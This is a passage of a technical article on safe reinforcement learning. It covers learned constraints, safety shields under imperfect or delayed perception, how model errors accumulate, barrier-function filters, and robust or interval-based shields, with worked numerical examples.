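| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

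The new method at least comes much closer to the true map. Even the robots with the true map hit obstacles in three of the mazes because their steering cut corners, so a perfect safety property would not have prevented every violation. In harder tasks with simulated walking robots, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. In the best case, a four-legged robot broke the rule on 2.8 of every 1,000 steps instead of 87.5.

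The direction of an error matters as much as its size. In one test, the constraint was known to be a boundary line, and the methods had to find only its position. The robot had to stay above −3. An optimisation based on the learned dynamics put the line at −2.05, which would keep the robot out of almost one unit of safe ground. ICSDICE put it at −3.99, which would let the robot enter almost one unit of forbidden ground.

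### Moving an inferred rule to another machine

Even a successful inference from demonstrations may recover something other than the original rule. A safe expert avoids every state from which failure is unavoidable, including states where nothing has gone wrong yet, so we cannot tell from demonstrations which states are forbidden and which inevitably lead to them. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that, under idealised conditions, the inferred constraint is the set containing both kinds of state, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. A shield's backward search finds the same kind of set, everything outside the winning region W, and that set depends on how the machine moves.

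In the water tank, an expert never lets the level reach 96 litres when the valve is one second into its three, because this state is outside the winning region. An algorithm that learns from the expert's behaviour would learn to avoid the state too, although no water has spilled. With a slower pipe, the same state is harmless, so the rule is needlessly strict. If the pipe is faster, copying the expert's habit of opening the valve at 93 litres leads to the overflow described earlier. The inferred set is still useful for the faster pipe if someone recalculates the shield with the new flow rate, since the set contains every truly forbidden state.

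Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for vehicles. A policy retrained on the new vehicle with the old inferred constraint is either close to optimal or too cautious, provided that some policy can satisfy the constraint. In a simulated experiment with a round obstacle, they inferred constraints from about 200 demonstrations by an agile car and by a sluggish one. Both constraints resembled the sets they had calculated from the physics, and the set for the sluggish car was larger.

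Their proof assumes that the experts visit every safe state at least occasionally, which removes the uncertainty about square 3. That assumption is more plausible when the demonstrations cover many different tasks, and the experiment used a method designed for such demonstrations, from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023). In the grid, a few experts who had to cross along the bottom row would have shown whether square 3 was safe.

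*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that learning a single reward that includes a penalty for breaking the constraint, instead of keeping the constraint separate, may produce a reward that does not carry over to different dynamics or different safety constraints.

### When the sensors report the wrong state

A shield looks up the allowed actions for the state its labels indicate, so one wrong reading can cause an accident. If the tank holds 96 litres and a faulty gauge shows 90, the shield lets the agent open the valve, which can add up to 6 litres and bring the level as high as 102.

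The shield of Carr and colleagues, described in the previous section, handles ambiguous readings if the designer can list the observations that each state can produce. Nobody can write such a list for a camera, so *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics instead. Its example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network classifies each image as one of 15 states, which combine five positions relative to the centre line with three headings.

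The network gives every state a probability, and an ordinary system would act on the most probable one. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of states that is likely to contain the true one. In its standard form, it works as follows:

1. Take calibration images whose true states are known and which the network did not see in training. For each, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state.
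2. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off q. With 825 images and a target of 95%, q is the 785th smallest score.
3. For a new image, keep every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

A clear image may leave one state in the set and a blurred one several. The method guarantees that

P(the true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate chosen in advance, here 5%. This holds however bad the network is, because a bad network simply produces large sets.

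The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set:

allowed(set) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ λ for every s in the set }

Here risk(s, a) is the same look-ahead risk that probabilistic shields use, and λ is the limit. Suppose the network cannot tell whether the aircraft is on the centre line or near the left edge. Turning left is too risky near the left edge, so the shield allows only going straight or turning right. If the set of possible positions also includes one near the right edge, the shield rules out turning right too. Sometimes the shield leaves the aircraft no allowed action.

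The rule checks whether an action is safe now in each possible state, but it assumes perfect perception from then on. More accurate calibration cannot fix this weakness. For example, going straight may be safe in two possible states, even though one requires a left turn next and the other a right turn. If the next image is just as ambiguous, no action is safe in both. Carr and colleagues' shield avoids this problem because it plans ahead with whole sets of possible states.

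### From one image to a whole run

The coverage guarantee applies to a single image from the same source as the calibration images. A run contains many images, and the chance of at least one miss grows with each. The aircraft in the paper, for example, operates for up to 30 steps. If misses are independent, the chance that all T sets in a run contain the true state is (1 − α)^T. Without independence, that chance is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − Tα.

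| Coverage per step | All 30 sets correct, independent misses | All 30 sets correct, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0% |
| 99% | 74% | 70% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 85% |

A miss may not cause an accident, since the action may be safe anyway. But a designer who wants 95% confidence over 100 steps, without assuming independence, needs α = 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration images. With fewer, the only set that meets the target is the set of all states, and the shield may allow no action.

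These figures still depend on the images in use resembling those in the calibration data. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a small robot, which stood in for the aircraft, at random points on a simulated taxiway. A moving aircraft does not visit states at random, and the shield changes where it goes. The guarantee is an average, so coverage of 95% over 15 equally common states can mean 100% in fourteen and 25% in the last. An aircraft that spends much of its time in that last state then has coverage far below 95%.

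The researchers acknowledge the gap. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded aircraft, rebuilding the shield and repeating the process, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want. They do prove that, for an aircraft that has perfect perception and never gets stuck, the risk over a run of T steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^T. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, this bound is 96%, so it is of little use for long runs even when every label is right.

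The test of the conformal shield used 5,500 images, 15% of them for calibration. It compared coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% and risk limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, using the model checker PRISM to calculate how the aircraft would fare. Higher coverage made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck with no allowed action. At 95% coverage, it completed its run more often than with a shield that treated the network's best guess as correct. At the two higher levels, it completed fewer runs because it got stuck so often. Part of the drop in accidents therefore comes from runs that ended early. That is acceptable for an aircraft that can stop on the taxiway and call for help, but less so for one in the air.

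PRISM used a table of how often the network had produced each set of states in each true state, measured on separate test images, and did not process any images itself. Using such a table assumes that errors at successive steps are unrelated once the true states are known. Sun glare that blinds a camera for ten seconds would break that assumption and make the calculated probabilities wrong.

### Readings that arrive late

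A shield can also fail when a correct reading arrives late. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. If the car can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a shield with up-to-date readings can prevent the collision. If the reading arrives 1.5 seconds late, the car has travelled 15 metres and no longer has enough room to stop. The ordinary shield's winning region includes positions from which the car can avoid a collision only by reacting immediately, which a delay makes impossible.

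In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields that account for delayed observations. With a delay of δ steps, the shield receives the state from δ steps ago and has a record of the actions the agent has chosen since then. It can use these to compute every state the environment might be in now. Whether an action is allowed depends on both the old state and the later actions, so the shield needs a memory of δ actions.

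A direct calculation would be very large, because the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay. The researchers therefore adapt an existing method that first solves the game without delay, then increases the delay one step at a time. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one either, so the computer deletes such states before moving on to the next delay. When the finished shield has to replace an action, it picks an allowed one that leaves the agent as far as possible from danger, averaged over the states the environment might be in. Another version favors states that would remain safe under the longest delay.

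The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver. In the first scenario, two cars approach a crossing and the shield controls one of them. The model divides time into steps of half a second, distance into steps of 2 metres and speed into steps of 1 metre per second. To keep the model conservative, they overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. The shielded car avoided a collision in every situation they tried, with delays of up to three steps. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier and intervene for longer.

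In the second scenario, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction per step, so after three steps the shield must allow for the pedestrian being 3 metres from the last reported position. The car never broke the safety rule here either, but it occasionally reached a state in which the shield allowed no action. This cannot happen with a conservative model, so the model was not fully conservative. The researchers attribute the problem to rounding positions and speeds to the nearest step.

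A simpler test measured the drawbacks of the extra caution. A robot collects treasures in a grid while a child chases it, and the shield has to prevent collisions. The scores and interventions are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The last column gives the time needed to compute the shield for the pedestrian scenario.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions | Computing time, pedestrian scenario |
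|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 34 seconds |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 119 seconds |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures. The designer also has to choose the longest delay in advance, and a shield computed for three steps no longer guarantees safety if a congested network delays a reading by four.

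## How errors in the transitions add up

A model can have the right variables, the right prohibitions and correct readings, and still predict the next state slightly wrong. Small errors at each step can matter a great deal over a thousand steps. The harm depends on the kind of error and on what is being guaranteed.

### A small error at every step

Researchers often measure the error in a transition distribution by its total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to the same set of outcomes. If the model gives a drone a 2% chance of hitting a building and a 98% chance of flying on, and the true figures are 2.1% and 97.9%, the total variation is 0.001. Let η be the largest such error over all states and actions.

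If the agent follows the same policy in the model and in the environment, its chances of reaching an unsafe state within H steps differ by at most H times η:

|risk in the environment − risk in the model| ≤ H · η

Suppose one run takes place in the model and another in the environment, both starting from the same state. If two next-state distributions differ by at most η, they share at least 1 − η of their probability, so we can link the random draws to make both runs move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. While the runs stay together, either both have reached an unsafe state or neither has, so the difference in risk is at most the probability that they separate. The chance of separating is at most η at each step, and so at most H · η over H steps.

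This sum overstates the danger a little, because a pair can separate only once. The chance of staying together for all H steps is at least (1 − η)^H, which gives the sharper bound 1 − (1 − η)^H. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive it by tracking how much probability the two distributions still share after each step. For η = 0.001, the bounds are:

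| Steps | Simple bound, H · η | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | Over 100% | 99.3% |

A robot that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. By then the simple bound no longer limits the risk, even though no probability in the model is off by more than 0.1 percentage points. To keep the extra risk below 1% over those 1,000 steps, the designer would need η to be at most 0.00001.

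The same bound applies to imperfect state abstractions. AlwaysSafe requires merged states to have equal probabilities of reaching each abstract state. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) studies looser conditions, under which two states with the same labels need to match each other's transition probabilities only to within ε. The risks from those two states over k steps then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The paper also describes a case in which the difference is exactly that large, so no smaller bound holds without further assumptions.

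Expected costs are more sensitive still. If each step costs at most 1, the error in the expected cost at step t is at most t · η, and adding these up over an episode gives

|real expected cost − modelled expected cost| ≤ η · H(H − 1) / 2

With η = 0.001, this bound is about 5 for an episode of 100 steps and about 500 for one of 1,000. Lobel and Parr's sharper bound lowers the second figure to 368, which is still a large error for a method that guarantees an expected cost of at most 25.

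### Why the real error is often smaller

These bounds describe the worst case, in which the model makes its largest error at every step and every error makes the system look safer than it is. A real model's errors may occur mostly in states where there is no danger. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that bounds of this kind also approach 1 over long periods because they ignore that runs can no longer add to the error once they have reached the state in question.

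A better bound is available if runs tend to end quickly. Let N be the number of steps until a run either reaches an unsafe state or reaches one from which it can never become unsafe, such as a drone that has landed. Spork and colleagues show that, even with no time limit, the two risks differ by at most

ε · E(N)

If a flight takes 40 steps on average, an error of 0.001 per step changes the total risk by at most 4 percentage points. This bound holds even without a fixed limit on the number of steps.

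However, this holds only if the model is right about which states are permanently out of danger. Spork and colleagues show what can happen when it isn't, with an example in which two states match to within ε but the chance of eventually reaching the target is 0 from one and 1 from the other. This happens for every ε above zero, because the model can have almost the right probabilities and still be wrong about which outcomes are possible.

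### A wrong probability and a missing transition

A shield that guarantees zero violations uses only the transition graph, so wrong probabilities don't affect the guarantee. But if the graph is missing a transition to an unsafe state, the shield may allow the action that can cause that transition.

Suppose the omitted transition leads to a crash with probability 0.001 each time the agent takes a certain action, and the agent takes it at every step. The chance of at least one crash in 1,000 steps is

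1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 10,000 training episodes of that length, about 6,300 would end in a crash. The model would give the risk as zero throughout.

This is the same 63% as in the table above, which follows from the example Lobel and Parr use to show that their bound cannot be improved. They compare two models with two states each. In the first model, the first state always leads back to itself, while in the second, the run moves from there to the second state with probability η at each step. If the second state is a crash, the first model is missing the transition that leads to it.

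The two kinds of error affect the three common guarantees differently. In the table below, q is the probability of a missing transition to an unsafe state, and the costs are again at most 1 per step.

| What the model promises | Right graph, probabilities off by at most η | One missing transition, everything else exact |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | Still no violations | Risk of up to 1 − (1 − q)^H |
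| Risk of at most p within H steps | Risk of at most p + Hη | Risk of at most p + Hq |
| Expected cost of at most c | At most c + ηH(H − 1)/2 | At most c + qH(H − 1)/2 |

A missing transition adds one more small error to the two weaker guarantees, which degrade gradually. The absolute guarantee can hold despite any error in the probabilities, but a single missing transition can break it.

Missing transitions can also make a dangerous state look safe, but not the reverse. According to *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the graph alone determines whether a reachability probability is exactly 0 or 1, and removing transitions never increases the number of states from which the target can be reached.

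Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves a general version of this contrast for runs with no time limit. If two models allow the same transitions, their best achievable chances of meeting an objective get closer as their transition probabilities do. If they allow different transitions, the best chance can be 0 in one model and 1 in the other, however close the probabilities are. This can happen even in a system where nobody makes any choices.

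For models that allow the same transitions but give them different probabilities, Chatterjee bounds the resulting difference by (1 + ε/p)^(2n) − 1, where ε is the largest error in any probability, p is the smallest probability above zero and n is the number of states. The bound grows with the number of states but not with time. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.1, it is 22% for 10 states, and from 35 states on it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

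Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume that the transitions are known but their probabilities are not, because people typically know which variables an event can change. Many newer methods make the same assumption. For example, Brorholt and Galesloot (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent explores but take the transition graph as known. The assumption is plausible for software, where someone can read the code to see what each command changes, but less convincing for machines in the physical world. The faster inflow pipe, the turning aircraft and the pedestrian away from a crosswalk were all missing transitions. In each case, people knew which variables could change but were wrong about how far or in which direction.

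### Safety filters that fail by a limited distance

A transition graph doesn't record how far apart states are, so a transition missing from the model can lead to any state, including directly to the worst one. Engineers who control robots and vehicles often use a different kind of safety component, in which a small error in the dynamics leads to a small breach of the safety limit.

It relies on a barrier function h, which gives every state a number. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot near a line it must not cross, h can be the distance to the line in metres. The filter allows only commands for which

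h′ ≥ −α · h

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from the line may approach it at 1 metre per second, and a robot 1 metre away at only half that speed. Since the permitted speed shrinks to zero at the line, the robot never crosses it.

Now let the model be wrong by up to δ, so that h can fall faster than predicted. For example, the floor may slope towards the line and carry the robot along at an extra 0.2 metres per second. The filter then achieves only

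h′ ≥ −α · h − δ

At h = −δ/α, the right-hand side is −α · (−δ/α) − δ = 0. h cannot fall below this value, so the breach is never deeper than δ/α. With α = 0.5 per second and δ = 0.2 metres per second, the breach is at most 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 metres deep.

Running the robot for longer hardly increases how far it goes past the line. In the worst case, a robot that starts 2 metres from the line crosses it after about 3.6 seconds, is 0.38 metres past it after 10 seconds, and is still no more than 0.4 metres past it after an hour. The H · η bound keeps growing because nothing in a general Markov decision process corrects an earlier error. In this example, the filter continuously measures the robot's position and, once the robot is over the line, pushes it back harder the further it has gone.

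Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call this property input-to-state safety. A set of safe states has it if disturbances can push the system only into a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the disturbance's strength. Engineers had long added a buffer for such errors, but Kolathaya and Ames observe that there was no method for calculating how big it had to be. In the example, the designer can draw the line 0.4 metres before the real one, and the robot will never cross the real one.

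An ordinary barrier function does not always have this property. In one of their examples, a quantity x changes at the rate

x′ = −x + x² · u

where u is the command, and x must stay at or below 2. The command u = 0 is safe, because x then shrinks on its own. But if a disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x is 2, x grows at a rate of −2 + 4 = 2, and it keeps growing without limit. The disturbance is constant, but its effect is proportional to x² and so increases as x moves away from the safe set. No fixed δ covers it.

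Kolathaya and Ames correct this by adding a term to the command. The term pushes the system towards safety, and pushes hardest where the command has the most influence on h. In this example, the term is −x². With it, a disturbance of size d can carry x past the limit by at most d²/4, so a disturbance of 1 leaves x at or below 2.25. They prove that the correction works in general, provided that the system can carry out the stronger command.

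The designer still needs to know how large the error can be. If the slope carries the robot at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.2, the breach can reach 1 metre and the buffer is too small. The function h must also describe the right hazard, since a robot with no cliff on its map will not slow down for one. A larger α reduces δ/α but lets the robot approach the line faster, so it needs better brakes.

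### Training for a whole set of models

A designer can also prepare for wrong dynamics by training the agent on more than one version of them. Robust constrained reinforcement learning looks for a policy that keeps the expected cost below its bound for every transition function in a set 𝒫:

maximise the reward, such that the highest expected cost under any P in 𝒫 is at most c

Researchers test such methods by training a policy and then changing the dynamics. These experiments show what happens when a policy that meets its cost bound in one set of conditions has to work in another. They don't include a shield between the policy and the environment, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often a shield with the same model errors would fail.

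An early example comes from Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They used three simulated machines: a cart that balances a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. During training, the agent acted only in the normal simulator. At each step, though, altered versions of the simulator also computed what would have happened next, and the robust methods learned from the worst of these outcomes. The tests then used values that the agent had not encountered:

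| What changed | Normal value | Values in training | Values in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the cart's pole | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Length of the walker's thigh | 0.225 | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
| Length of the walker's torso | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| Length of the four-legged robot's shin | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 |

Mankowitz and colleagues report the overshoot, which is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, or zero if the cost stays within the limit. The results below are averages over six tasks. Each cell gives the figures for two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

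| Training prepared for the worst case in | Overshoot | Reward (at most 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 and 0.19 | 673 and 599 |
| Reward only | 0.17 and 0.19 | 708 and 686 |
| Cost only | 0.11 and 0.12 | 684 and 674 |
| Both | 0.10 and 0.10 | 734 and 752 |

In five of the six tasks the limit was only 0.1 or 0.115, so an average overshoot of 0.18 is large. Preparing for the worst case in both reward and cost reduced the overshoot by almost half, to 0.10, and also raised the reward. Preparing for the worst reward alone hardly reduced it, which suggests that general robustness doesn't produce safety as a by-product. The remaining overshoot is still a violation, which is not surprising because all the torso and shin lengths in the tests lie outside the range used in training, where the robust objective gives no guarantee. On one task the robust policies stayed so far below the limit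 that the researchers thought they might be too cautious.

Their method has no guarantee for the policies it produces during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) adds one. Its algorithm first improves the policy under the transitions worst for reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the constraint under the transitions worst for safety. The paper compares this algorithm with PCPO, which enforces constraints but assumes its model is correct, and with a robust method that ignores constraints. The constraint in these tests is a minimum for a second kind of reward.

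| Task | Required minimum | Which methods met it |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's problem | 2.5 | Only the new method |
| N-chain | 6 | All three |
| Frozen Lake | 0.7 | Only the new method |

The new method also met its constraint in a simulated robot task with random disturbances. These results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The theorem bounds how far the policy can fall short after each update, but the bound grows roughly with the cube of the effective time horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and four actions, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if the divergence allowed between the old and new policies at each update is below about 10⁻¹⁵.

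The choice of 𝒫 matters at least as much as the algorithm. In these three tasks, Sun and colleagues define 𝒫 by KL divergence, which is infinite if a model allows a transition that the original model rules out. Such a set protects against wrong probabilities, but however large the designer makes it, it contains no model with a transition missing from the original.

Algorithms for constrained problems often turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty, which gives the right answer if a condition called strong duality holds. When an algorithm considers many possible models, strong duality may fail if the transitions that are worst for reward differ from those that are worst for cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents an algorithm that works without it.

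*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any moment instead of the total cost, which is closer to what "never exceed this speed" means. The robust policy was trained on a simulated running robot with disturbances of strength 2.0 and tested with disturbances of strength 1.5. It stayed below its limit and earned more reward than the three methods it was compared with. Because the disturbances were weaker than in training, this is an easier test than running a walker with a much longer torso.

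### From the simulator to real robots

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, from policies trained in simulation and then run on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The usual way to prepare a policy for real hardware is domain randomization, which trains it in many simulators with different physical properties and averages the results. The average can meet a safety limit that some of the simulators exceed. If half the simulators give a cost of 0 and half give 0.2, the average meets a limit of 0.1, but a real robot that resembles the second half has twice the permitted cost.

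That is roughly what happened. On both the car and the robot, policies trained with domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both settings. The robot also completed all its trials with SPiDR without falling, but when it used an earlier robust method with default settings, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The researchers ran five trials with the car and ten with the robot for each policy, so the difference is clear but the exact rates are uncertain.

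SPiDR starts from a bound that resembles the ones above:

real cost ≤ average cost in simulation + γL / (1 − γ) · average mismatch

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) acts as a time horizon, about 100 steps for γ = 0.99, and L measures how strongly future costs depend on the current state. The mismatch is a distance between the predicted and the real next state, which suits physical machines better than total variation does. If a simulator predicts that a car will stop at exactly 2 metres and the car stops at 2.01 metres, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value, although the error is one centimetre.

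The bound also averages the mismatch over the states that the policy visits, rather than taking the maximum over all states. Avoiding situations that the simulator models poorly can therefore make a policy safer. SPiDR encourages this by adding a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ. In three simulated tasks, comparing eight simulators was enough to keep the cost within its limit, and training took only slightly longer.

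Disagreement between simulators is only a substitute for their mismatch with reality, which nobody can measure without the real machine. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, they will agree, and the penalty will be small where it should be large. Indeed, As and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute works best when reality lies close to the simulated versions. They partly tested this weakness in a simulated race-car task by training in a simulator that lacked effects present in the test. Of the four methods, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

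## Estimating transition probabilities with a safety margin

A robust method plans for a set of possible dynamics, which the researchers chose by judgement in the experiments described so far. A designer can instead derive the set from data by counting what happened after each action and putting an interval around each estimated probability. The designer then computes the shield for the worst values inside the intervals. The safety margin shrinks as the data accumulate, but it protects only against sampling error.

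### What a thousand trials can show

Suppose k of N trials of action a in state s lead to state s′. The obvious estimate of the transition probability is k/N. The Clopper-Pearson interval around this estimate contains the values that the data do not clearly contradict. Its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer such transitions would have a τ/2 chance of occurring, and its lower end is the probability at which k or more would. The interval has at least a 1 − τ chance of containing the true probability, whatever that probability is.

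The most important case for safety is an accident that never happened in the data. With k = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end p follows from

(1 − p)^N = τ/2, so p = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

For τ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, this gives a bound of about 0.0037. More trials lower the bound but never bring it to zero, so samples alone cannot rule out a transition, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out.

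All of a shield's intervals must also be right at once. The usual solution is to divide the permitted error among them. For 10,000 transitions and an overall error of 5%, each interval gets τ = 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, and the upper bound after 1,000 trials rises from 0.0037 to about 0.013. Making τ 10,000 times smaller raises the bound only about 3.5-fold because the bound depends on the logarithm of τ.

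Many methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which puts a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2N) on either side of the estimate. The table compares the upper bounds for a transition that never occurred.

| Trials | Clopper-Pearson, one transition | Clopper-Pearson, 10,000 transitions | Hoeffding, 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.121 | 0.254 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| 20,000 | 0.00018 | 0.00064 | 0.018 |

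Hoeffding's margin is the same for a rare event as for a coin flip. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft found in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that Clopper-Pearson gives narrower intervals when the probability is close to 0 or 1, as the probability of an accident usually is. They also save samples by using the transition graph. If an action has only two possible outcomes, for example, estimating the probability of one also gives the other. Together, their improvements reduced the samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

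Even a narrow interval can allow a lot of risk over many steps, because errors in the transition probabilities can add up. Suppose the unseen transition leads to a crash and the agent takes the action at each of 100 steps. A bound of 0.013 per step then allows a total crash risk of up to 72%. To bring that limit below 1%, someone would have to try the action about 128,000 times without a crash.

### Ruling a transition out

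When runs have no time limit, intervals alone may not give any guarantee. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain this with a coin tossed until it lands on heads. The chance of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has a positive probability and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails can show which is true. The usual remedies are the two assumptions mentioned earlier: a known transition graph, which sets the probability of every transition outside it to zero, or a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists.

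Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe how to use p_min to rule out unseen transitions. They add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states that appeared in the data. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition. With p_min = 0.01 and the same τ as for 10,000 transitions, this takes 1,284 trials if the action always has the same result. It takes about 208,000 if two outcomes are equally likely, because both lower ends must be close to one half before their total passes 0.99. Directly calculating the chance of missing a next state requires far fewer trials. A next state with a probability of at least 0.01 has a chance of at most about 2.5 in a million of not appearing in 1,284 trials, however the other outcomes are distributed.

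Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, call a known p_min "a relatively light assumption" in many realistic cases. Their examples are chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known bounds, and models written in PRISM's language, where a program can read off the smallest probability. It is a stronger assumption for a machine that can break. Suppose a valve jams once in 10,000 operations and the designer has assumed p_min = 0.001. After about 12,900 trials, the direct calculation would justify ruling out any outcome that has not yet occurred. There is a 28% chance that the valve will not have jammed by then, in which case the model would give jamming a probability of exactly zero. Without the assumption, the interval would still allow a jamming probability of up to 0.001.

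### A shield for the worst values

To build a shield from such intervals, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first compute a cautious estimate β of the risk from each state. For unsafe states β is 1, and for all others

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ]

where 𝒫(s, a) contains every probability distribution that fits the intervals. The right-hand side is called the robust Bellman operator. It is the ordinary risk calculation with an imaginary adversary added, who picks the most dangerous probabilities that the data allow. A computer applies it repeatedly until the values settle.

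Consider a drone whose next move has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Risk from there (β) | Interval | Point estimate | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Windy cell | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Open air | 0 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The adversary cannot raise every probability to its upper end, because the probabilities must add up to 1. It assigns as much probability as possible to the crash and then to the windy cell. The risk of the move is then 0.04 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 9.2%, compared with 6% under the point estimates. If the limit is 8%, a shield based on point estimates allows the move, but the robust one blocks it.

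The shield then passes a risk budget from state to state as described earlier, but the average budget of the next states must now stay within the current budget under every P in 𝒫(s, a). The drone may make the move with a budget of 10%, which leaves 0.8 percentage points to distribute, but not with a budget of 8%.

If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy that obeys this shield violates the safety property with probability at most p, the initial budget, both during and after training. The researchers choose the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true probabilities. The remaining 5% chance of error differs from a 5% limit on risk, which would apply to each run separately. Every run uses a shield built from the same data, so if those data are misleading, the shield can be wrong in every run.

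The paper also proves that the reward lost by using the shield decreases as the intervals shrink. This result additionally requires that the sequence of abstract states and actions determine the full history. The condition holds in the paper's version of Pac-Man, where the abstraction drops the coins but the player's path determines which coins are gone. In one of the media-streaming tasks, the abstraction drops the fill level of a buffer, which changes at random, so only the safety result applies.

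### Exact, point-estimate and robust shields compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested four shields on two versions each of Pac-Man, media streaming and a grid world with bombs. The first two shields followed the method of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one using the true probabilities and the other using point estimates. The other two were robust shields, one with a known transition graph and one with a graph inferred from p_min. All but the first shield relied on samples of every action in every state, up to 20,000 for each pair. At that maximum, the bomb grid, which has 225 cells and five actions, would require 22.5 million simulated moves.

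With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the risk limit. Both robust shields stayed within the limit. They earned less at first but approached the results of the exact shield as the samples grew. With too few samples, building a robust shield was sometimes impossible. In a version of Pac-Man where the player slips, the worst case within the wide intervals exceeded the permitted risk from the start.

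The experiments are stronger evidence for the comparison with point estimates than for the guarantee. Each measurement of safety used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, 45 episodes without a violation are compatible with a risk of up to 7.9%, so they are too few to check the 5% limit in ordinary Pac-Man, or the 1% limit in a task where the agent must reach a medic soon after touching a bomb. The limit in the other four tasks was 50%, which is easier to check, but we can learn little from it about applications where accidents matter.

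People still supplied the state abstraction in all these tests. For Pac-Man, it keeps only the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, which gives 4,624 abstract states. Each of these corresponds to up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins in the full game. The ghost chases the player with probability 0.4, and its behaviour does not depend on the coins, so dropping them is correct.

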